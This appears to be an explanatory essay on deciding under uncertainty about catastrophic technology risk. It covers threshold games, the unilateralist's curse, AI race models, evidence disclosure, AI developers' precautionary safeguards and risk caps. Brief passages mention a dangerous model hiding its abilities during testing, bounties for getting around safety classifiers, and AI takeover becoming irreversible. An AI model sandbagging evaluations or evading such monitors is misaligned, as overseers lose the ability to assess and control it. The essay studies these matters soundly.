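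*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that when players knew the threshold for catastrophe, avoiding it was a coordination game, and they were almost certain to cooperate. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. But uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed.

A simple calculation, separate from the experiment, shows why. Ten players can each buy units of protection at a price of 1, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 30. If the group is known to need exactly 100 units to prevent the catastrophe and nine players have bought ten each, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 30. Every player faces this same choice when the other nine have bought ten each, so everyone pays. If the loss is equally likely to be 15 or 45, the average is still 30 and the choice is the same.

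Now suppose the group may need from 50 to 150 units, with every amount equally likely. The average is still 100, but an extra unit now lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That is worth 0.30 to the player who buys it and 3 to the group. Nobody buys any protection, although the group would gain by buying all 150 units.

If the range is only 90 to 110, an extra unit within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 1.50 to the buyer, and cooperation is stable again. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range is wider than 30 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derive such a dividing line from theory and test it experimentally in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Research could therefore restore cooperation by narrowing the range, without finding the exact threshold,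 but narrowing it too little might achieve nothing.

In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally hurt coordination, most of all when players did not know how likely the possible thresholds were. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the cost fairly. Players still cooperate more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists, but not where it is, than when the harm is gradual.

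These experiments are relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's hopeful result because the two firms in that model know exactly where the safety threshold is and can agree to stay on it. Firms that didn't know where danger begins, or disagreed about it, would have no such obvious place to stop. The comparison is limited, though, because everyone's contributions add up in the experiments, so each player can hope that others will fill the gap, while in the model only the leader's capability creates danger. A leader that stays well within any plausible threshold can therefore keep both firms safe until its rival catches up.

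## What happens when actors hold different evidence?

The rivals in these race models all hold the same belief about how dangerous the technology is. In practice, each developer runs its own tests, keeps many of the results private and has to guess what the others have found.

### Games of incomplete information

In a game of incomplete information, at least one player lacks a fact that affects the payoffs. Each player receives a private signal, such as a test result, and knows how likely each signal is in each possible state of the world. A player's strategy specifies what it will do after each signal it might receive. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player could expect to do better by changing only its own strategy, given its signal and what that signal implies about the other players' signals.

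Suppose two actors in the deployment example, which uses illustrative figures, each run the test that flags 70% of high-risk technologies and 10% of low-risk ones. The tests' errors are independent, and neither actor sees the other's result. An actor whose test raises no flag estimates the mean risk at 1.7% and plans to deploy. If it then sees the other actor refuse to deploy, it can infer that the other test raised a flag. Given both results, the mean risk is 4.9%, just above the 4.8% cutoff, so it should refuse too.

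This inference works only if the actor knows the other's motives. A company that receives the whole gain and bears a quarter of the loss will deploy if the risk is below about 17%. It would deploy even after a flag, when the mean risk is 9.3%, so others can't infer its test result from its decision to deploy. A company that holds back may have found a danger, or may not have finished building the technology.

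An actor may also need to know what its rival thinks it believes. In one version of the RAND game between two states, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2 and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Suppose both states start out thinking that the risk is almost certainly 1%, so both plan to accelerate. One of them then privately learns that the risk is 20%. It now does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to hold back too. The rival will accelerate if it hasn't seen the evidence, and if it has, it must also judge whether the first state will hold back. Both states could therefore know that the race is too dangerous and still accelerate, because neither knows that the other has seen the evidence.

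Evidence about the risk affects actors differently from evidence about a rival's capability. A shared catastrophe would hurt every actor, so a finding that the technology is dangerous is useful to all of them. Even actors with identical aims can make mistakes if their findings differ. News that one developer is ahead matters only because the developers are competing, and it can help one while harming another.

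### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each go ahead alone. Suppose a technology is harmful, and each of N actors independently has a probability p of judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them deploys it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

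If five actors each have a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one deploys is 41%. With twenty actors, it is 88%.

The unilateralist's curse can arise when any one actor can go ahead alone, even if no one is selfish or biased. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the larger the group, the further that estimate tends to be above the truth. Beneficial technologies have no matching problem, because a few overcautious actors can't stop someone else from going ahead.

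Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859. He reportedly thought a few would do little harm, but rabbits became the country's most hated pests. The winner's curse is a similar problem in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

### Correcting for the most optimistic actor

An actor's decision to deploy a technology changes the outcome only if all the others decide against it. The actor can therefore ask what the technology would be worth if all the others had judged it not worth deploying. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value and the error in each actor's estimate both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A lone actor should deploy if its estimate is above zero. If there are two actors, each should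 deploy only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1.

Actors can also pool their evidence, or defer to the group by following existing laws, holding a vote or letting one member decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, keeps the decision from falling automatically to the most optimistic actor. Actors can defer without changing their minds about the technology.

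The table compares these remedies when five actors each run the 70%/10% test. The actors have the same payoff, and a second deployment adds no gain or risk.

| How the five actors decide | Chance of deploying the high-risk kind | Chance of deploying the low-risk kind | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 83% | Almost 100% | 0.44 |
| Each corrects for being decisive | 58% | 96% | 0.50 |
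| One chosen actor follows its test | 30% | 90% | 0.54 |
| All pool their results, or take a majority vote | 16% | 99% | 0.65 |
| Any actor can veto | 0.2% | 59% | 0.42 |

Five actors who each follow their own test do worse than one actor with one test, although they have five times as much evidence between them. An actor's decision to deploy changes the outcome only if the other four refuse, and this is hard to correct for when the test has only two results. An actor whose own test raised no flag, but who assumed that the other four tests did, would be 99% sure that the technology was high-risk and would refuse. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever deploy, and a refusal would no longer be evidence of a flag. Without communication, the best shared plan is for each actor whose test raises no flag to deploy with a probability of 53%.

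People also find this correction hard to make. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which construction managers with bidding experience did no better than students at avoiding the winner's curse. Pooling evidence works better in the example, but actors may not know who else could deploy, and some evidence is dangerous to share. Deferring to national law leaves the decision to whichever country is most permissive. But scientists have managed to act together. In 1974, American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

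The bias reverses when any actor can block a decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. In the table, a veto stops nearly all high-risk technologies but also 41% of low-risk ones. An actor with a veto should therefore correct for being the most pessimistic by assuming that everyone else wants to go ahead.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who described the urns, also leaked the Pentagon Papers, and most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such successes better than failures, and that the curse may have offset a strong bias against independent action. The historical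 record is also a poor guide to catastrophe, because the only mistakes in it are ones that people survived.

### When actors rely on the same data

The 41% figure applies when the actors' errors are independent. But developers who use the same public tests and read the same research may all miss the same danger. The table shows the chance of deploying a harmful technology when each of five actors has a 10% chance of judging it safe.

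| What deployment requires | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One actor judges it safe | 41% | 10% |
| A majority judges it safe | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five judge it safe | 0.001% | 10% |

When actors make the same errors, unilateral action is less dangerous, but votes and vetoes protect much less. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) finds the same pattern for two beliefs in a team that are each wrong 20% of the time. If one wrong belief is enough to cause a loss, the chance of loss falls from 36% when the errors are independent to 20% when they always occur together. The chance rises from 4% to 20% if a loss requires both beliefs to be wrong.

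Most real cases fall between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n correlated voters is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Five actors whose votes have a correlation (γ) of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand with a γ of 0.1 count as about ten. An actor that sees four rivals refuse should therefore not treat the refusals as four separate warnings if the rivals all used the same data.

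Discussion may not remove a shared error. In an experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups that began with a stronger common bias made worse predictions and earned less. The shared bias also led people to give other members' views more weight when they updated their own.

### How knowing a rival's position affects safety

Accurate evidence about capability can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

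A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. If each knows only its own, weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

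| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team doesn't know when its rival is close behind, so it takes fewer risks. The winner then takes large risks only if both teams are weak. As μ rises, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than close races do, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information. At low enmity and low μ, public information can be safer.

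In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

When the model includes luck, public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive. A state that knows it is far behind has little reason to take safety risks, and two close rivals gain little from taking them if luck will probably decide the race. In one example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous once m exceeds about 6, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly affects who wins. High decisiveness doesn't always reverse the ranking, though.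 In the table, public information is still safer when e is 0.5 and μ is 1, even though luck plays no part.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, which believed it was far behind, rapidly built its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented that race. In space, however, the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest and spurred the Americans on.

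These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody measured how decisive the races were. Some are also hard to classify. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues treat South Africa's secret nuclear programme as close to a capable leader, although it had built only about six weapons by 1990.

A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Openness about capability may therefore be safer early in a race than near its end. Secrecy also has a drawback, because a longer deployment lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, as in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

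Rivals could also reduce what they stand to lose by coming second. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend Armstrong and colleagues' model by having every firm promise to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If enmity is 1, the leader is 0.5 ahead, and firms pledge half the profit to causes where they value each donated dollar at 60% of a dollar kept, the leader's safety level rises from 50% to 80%. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. They don't analyse pledges by firms that know only their own capability, because signing could be a signal, for example that a firm might expect to lose.

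### When actors share evidence of danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no formal model in which rivals choose whether to disclose evidence of a shared catastrophic danger. More general disclosure models still help explain the incentives.

Suppose one state in the RAND game can prove what it has learned about the risk. If it finds a 20% risk while its rival is about to accelerate, it expects a payoff of −14 from a race. It has good reason to share the evidence, because both states could then hold back and get 6.

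Now suppose both states are holding back because they put the mean risk at 2.9%, and one discovers that the risk is only 1%. Its expected payoff is 7 if it keeps this secret and accelerates alone, but 5 if it shares the evidence, because both states then accelerate. So it does better by hiding evidence of safety. But a rival that knows the state ran a test can infer from its silence that the risk is low, and will accelerate too.

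If people know that an actor has evidence and could easily prove any finding that helped it, they treat its silence as a sign of the opposite finding. Economists call this unravelling. It can hurt even the party that the evidence was meant to help. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI system learns whether a defender is strong or weak. The AI would reveal strength to deter an attacker, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI, unless the AI can commit in advance to revealing nothing.

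A company facing a regulator wants to hide danger and prove safety, whereas a state that wants its rival to slow down has the opposite incentive. Suppose a regulator uses the 4.8% cutoff. If it knows that the company ran the 70%/10% test, it can treat silence as a flag and refuse permission. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the company ran the test, its estimate of the mean risk after silence is 3.8%, so it approves the technology and the company can conceal a flag. The regulator would refuse after silence only if it thought the chance of a test was above about 72%. Requiring companies to register tests before running them would make a flag harder to conceal.

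Evidence from consumer markets suggests that companies disclose selectively. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on nutrition labels, which found that makers of good products disclose voluntarily while makers of bad ones often don't. But silence isn't always a sign of bad news, because actors may have private reasons for disclosing or withholding evidence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about those reasons can lead actors to disclose unfavourable findings.

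A developer that reveals a danger before it has a solution may face lawsuits or lose customers. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without liability protection, actors may have strong reasons to suppress evidence of danger. They favoured sharing general findings widely but restricting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies, because the details could help people misuse the technology. A laboratory that demonstrates a dangerous new ability in its own system also shows rivals how far ahead it is when it warns them about the risk.

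Mandatory disclosure can also have side effects. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) predicts that, under certain conditions, requiring companies to report security incidents would lead those with good reputations to take more risks.

### Why rivals may not believe a warning

Economists call a warning without proof cheap talk, because sending it does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the standard result that cheap talk can convey information if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough. In the RAND game, each state benefits if its rival slows down, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Each state would therefore want to give the same warning in both cases, so its rival has no reason to believe the warning.

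*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a game in which every sender wants the receiver to cooperate. The receiver learns nothing from messages that don't directly reduce the sender's payoff, but messages can become partly informative if sending them reduces some senders' payoffs even slightly more than others'. Adding a second source may not help. According to *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), a receiver can always ignore one of two sources if sending messages doesn't directly reduce payoffs, and competition between sources matters more when misreporting does.

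A state could back up its warning by slowing down first. A pause is more convincing than words because a state that pauses alone may lose the race. But it doesn't prove there is danger, because a state that knows the risk is low could also gain by persuading its rival to pause. In the RAND game, a state that knows the risk is only 1% gets a payoff of 5 from a race and would get 6 if both paused. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies costly signals of this general kind, though for a state that wants to show it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival.

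Outside evaluators can make a developer's evidence easier to believe. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which evaluators work inside an AI company and publish a summary of their findings. The agreement could let the company block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. Outsiders would then know that evidence existed and could treat a decision to block it as a possible sign of danger.

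## How do developers and regulators write uncertainty into safety rules?

A regulator that has obtained a developer's evidence still needs a rule for what the evidence must show. It could limit the mean risk or the chance that the true risk is above some level. It could also use a precautionary trigger, which imposes safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger, even if nobody has shown that it exists.

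### Three rules for the same technology

In the deployment example, which uses illustrative figures, the mean risk is 2.9% and the cutoff is 4.8%. A regulator that limits the mean risk to 4.8% therefore lets the actor deploy. Suppose the regulator instead requires 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. The actor assigns a 10% probability to the high-risk kind, whose risk is 20%, so it is only 90% confident and is not allowed to deploy. Society then gives up an expected payoff of 0.39.

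A confidence limit can also be too lenient. Suppose another technology has a 96% chance of carrying a 1% risk and a 4% chance of being certain to cause a catastrophe. It meets the limit, because the actor is 96% confident that the risk is below 5%. But the mean risk is 4.96%, and deploying is worth −0.04. The limit depends on how likely the risk is to exceed 5%, but not on how far above 5% it might be.

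A precautionary trigger can still allow deployment. An actor that cannot rule out that its technology is the high-risk kind might have to buy a safeguard that makes the high-risk kind as safe as the low-risk kind. If the safeguard's price is 0.2, deploying with it is worth 0.59, which is more than deploying without it. The safeguard is unnecessary in the nine cases out of ten where the technology is low-risk, but the benefit in the tenth case outweighs the price paid in the other nine.

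| Rule | Result in the example | What the developer has to show | Cost of a false alarm about a low-risk technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk of at most 4.8% | Deploy | Nothing beyond the present estimate | 0.79, the whole expected gain |
| 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% | Refuse | Evidence that halves the chance of the high-risk kind | 0.79, the whole expected gain |
| Safeguard required unless the developer rules out the high-risk kind | Deploy with the safeguard | Evidence against the high-risk kind, to avoid the safeguard | 0.2, the price of the safeguard |

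### Who has to produce the evidence

The choice of rule affects whether a company wants to test its technology. Suppose a company receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss, and its test flags 70% of high-risk technologies and 10% of low-risk ones. Under a limit on mean risk, the company does better by not testing. It can deploy the untested technology with an expected payoff of 0.83. If it runs the test and the regulator sees the result, the expected payoff falls to 0.76, because a flag would raise the mean risk to 9.3% and stop the deployment.

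Under the confidence limit, the company gets nothing unless it tests. If the test raises no flag, the chance of the high-risk kind falls to 3.6%, which satisfies the regulator. The company therefore again expects 0.76 from testing, and it now has good reason to pay for the test. Four safe rounds of deployment would also satisfy the regulator, but the rule forbids the company from running them.

In other industries, the developer usually bears the burden of proof. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, examined nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers have to show that their products are safe enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed a similar rule for powerful AI. Before deployment, national authorities would have to approve a company's assessment that the risk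 of major harm is below an authorised level.

A deadline can move the burden back to the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

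### When developers could not rule out a danger

AI developers' own rules often tie safeguards to what a model can do, without quantifying the risk. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the AI Safety Level 3 protections required at this threshold, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

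Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the threshold for these protections but had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic decided at that point to prepare stronger protections for its next most advanced model, partly to have them ready and partly to start finding their faults. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for the stronger protections, though it did rule out the need for the next level up.

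The main change was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers, and made the model's weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. It reserved the right to return to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed they were enough.

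OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate a computer, as having "High" biological capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The system card also explains that test results alone might not settle the question, because they give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and better prompting or further training might bring out more. A model that can browse might also score too well by looking up the answers.

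According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive proof. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

In February 2026, OpenAI applied its High classification to cybersecurity for the first time, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It explained in more detail than before what would count as grounds for doubt. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test and treats strong results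 on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all the tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. Its measured ability changed little on two of the tests. It matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and scored 90%, up from 87%, on a test of exploiting known weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI uses the web application test to measure consistency, which it had judged inadequate in the predecessor.

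OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a change for users, in which automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. A month later, OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### What false alarms cost

A test that checks only necessary conditions for danger will raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that all the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones reach every threshold. Then 73% of the alarms are false. But any model that misses a threshold is harmless, so the safeguards apply to every dangerous model. This result fails if a dangerous model misses a threshold, for example by hiding its abilities during testing.

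GPT-5.3-Codex's High classification may have been a false alarm. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios and looked materially similar to GPT-5.2. Irregular describes the classification as a conservative approach to deployment. The result does not prove that the model lacked the capability, since other test methods might have revealed more of it.

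A false alarm does more harm with some safeguards than with others. OpenAI expected its monitors to affect a very small portion of traffic. Anthropic accepted that its classifiers would sometimes block legitimate content and need some extra computing power, and it created exemptions for vetted organisations. Both companies could still release their models. Charles Kolstad objects to precaution because a society cannot easily recover what it has spent on an unnecessary safeguard, but this objection is weaker for a filter that a company can switch off.

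In the deployment example, a safeguard that makes the high-risk kind of technology as safe as the low-risk kind improves the outcome by 3.99 if the technology is high-risk and by nothing otherwise. If the safeguard has a downside of 0.2 in either case, it is worth having when the chance of the high-risk kind is above 5%. If the downside is only 0.02, the threshold is 0.5%. Developers should therefore apply "cannot rule out" at a lower probability for a filter with a small downside than for a redesign with a large one, but their documents do not attach a probability to the phrase.

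### A ceiling of 1% a month

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, whose risk judgments Gan used for the compute allocation model, sets out four options for slowing AI development, including a temporary pause and minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. The option it considers ideal, if governments can carry it out well, is a cap on existential risk, for example 1% per company per month.

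Under a proposed risk cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the cap, so the cap limits mean risk. If three equally weighted assessors put the monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 3%, the average is 1.1% and the company breaches the cap, although two of the assessors consider its risk far below the cap.

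The 1% comes from a worked example that Gan also used. In it, the chance of an irreversible takeover is 75% over the 18 months from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts, if development runs at full speed. The cap could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project would set the actual limit somewhat higher, because the early months would probably be less risky than the later ones.

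The arithmetic works only for a fixed period and a fixed number of companies. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 42%. It would rise to 60% if the cap slowed them so that the same progress took 30 months, or if five companies ran the same monthly risk for 18 months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) similarly points out that discussions of risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

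The AI Futures Project concedes that the cap is enormously high compared with aviation, where US regulators allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But it thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve during very rapid progress. One advantage of the cap over limits on computing power is that a company could meet it by choosing a slower but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

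The cap depends on assessors accurately estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. An assessment of risk over the next few months would also give companies little reason to fund safety research with later benefits. The event is also hard to define, because a takeover might become irreversible long before it was obvious, perhaps when the head of a company could no longer turn off its data centre.

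### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

A government that caps catastrophic risk may also promise not to delay development so long that a rival overtakes it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises. In his scenario, no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The combined hazard rate of three companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 0.016 each.

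Gan reuses the laboratory from his compute allocation model. The laboratory serves customers and does both capability and safety research. Each AI model creates a hazard for as long as it is in use, and each advance in capability creates another. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both hazards by the same proportion and carries over to later AI models. Nobody knows how much protection a given amount of safety research provides, which Gan calls the research's productivity.

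Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, enough to make catastrophe 94% likely within a month. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. Even with all the computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months: 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If research is less productive, the halvings take proportionally longer, so both promises are possible only if

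productivity ≥ ln(unprotected hazard / ceiling) / (fastest learning rate × months allowed)

The logarithm is 4.05 and the fastest learning rate is 0.236 a month, so productivity must be at least 0.57 of the assumed value. Below that, the laboratory cannot produce the knowledge in time on any schedule. Meeting this bound does not guarantee success, because a laboratory that spent everything on safety would never develop the final model.

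Gan therefore proposes a plan that does both. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research that would have needed half of the laboratory's computing power needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, but customers get no service for 30 months.

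A promise has to hold at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out, much as a maxmin actor plans for its worst prior. Better evidence about safety research makes the promise cheaper:

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss of service value over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
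| 0.57 to 0.69 | Not known | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

The last row shows the cheapest plan of this kind, which starts with only 7.5 months of pure safety research. If productivity turned out to be 1, the more expensive plan would leave a risk of only 2%, so the cheapest plan would save customers money but leave a higher risk in that case.

All of these figures are assumed rather than measured. Gan takes the 75% and 40% risks from the AI Futures Project's example and chooses the productivity at which a year's pause at the start would reduce the first to the second. He notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling and productivity stayed the same, the formula would require only about 0.35 of the assumed productivity. Gan's analysis also leaves out the rival's behaviour and assumes that a regulator can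 observe hazard and that the danger ends once the final model is complete.

A monthly ceiling only weakly limits the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plans in the table do much better because their hazard is below the ceiling most of the time. A ceiling can also rule out plans that greatly reduce the total risk. In one case, a year-long pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 15% but still fails because the hazard exceeds the ceiling in the last months.

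A ceiling on risk leads to longer delays when safety research is less productive than expected. If it were half as productive as assumed, a laboratory that slowed down just enough to obey Gan's ceiling would finish 25 months late. Fixed shares of computing power would keep the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, the shares Gan tests would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating each dangerous model. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit fixes neither the dates nor the risk in advance, since the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives.

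### How public agencies treat risks without numbers

A government agency often has to justify a safety rule by comparing its costs and benefits. In the United States, the main guidance on this comparison is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argued that agencies tended to neglect catastrophes. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon left out extreme outcomes, and the Supreme Court had sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to value preventing a pandemic or controlling hostile AI.

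He proposed amending the circular so that agencies would estimate the probabilities and losses anyway, and rigorously justify the result in writing whenever it depended on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He wanted to stop agencies from taking dangerous actions without considering catastrophe, and to stop reviewers from demanding implausibly exact evidence for protective rules. Because the circular applies only to formal rulemaking, he also drafted broader principles, under which agencies should not ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

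Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some risks are too uncertain to quantify. He follows Friedman in arguing that a policymaker who has to choose is already acting on a probability. He also uses the "Dutch book" argument, which shows that inconsistent probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if a disaster happens, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, loses 20 cents either way because the two probabilities add up to more than one. The argument supports making estimates consistent, but consistent estimates can still be badly wrong.

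### The case against precautionary triggers

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) argues for precaution when a technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. In such cases, he thinks policymakers should choose the option with the best worst-case outcome. He replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities.

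Part of Tokson's case works against this worst-case rule. He denies that experts invent their estimates, and suggests multiplying the chances that people build superhuman AI, that it pursues the wrong goals and that it then destroys humanity. He draws on precedents for each, such as the extinctions that invasive species have caused. If those estimates are good enough to establish that the risk is more than trivial, a policymaker could also use them to compare expected losses with expected gains, whereas a worst-case rule would discard the estimates.

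Phillips-Robins calls the precautionary principle theoretically unjustified and practically indeterminate for extreme risks. The principle gives no clear answer when refusing a technology is also dangerous. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe but could also prevent a catastrophic pandemic. A rule that forbids any option that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both using AI and refusing it. Such a rule also does nothing about dangers that nobody has listed, and it requires the same response to a 1% chance of catastrophe as to a 50% chance.

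These objections are strongest when the rule triggers a ban. In the deployment example, suppose a technology has a 1% chance of being the high-risk kind. A ban then gives up an expected payoff of 0.75 to avoid an expected loss of about 0.03 from high-risk technologies. A safeguard that lowers the payoff by 0.02 and makes the high-risk kind as safe as the low-risk kind is still worth imposing, because it prevents an expected loss of 0.04.
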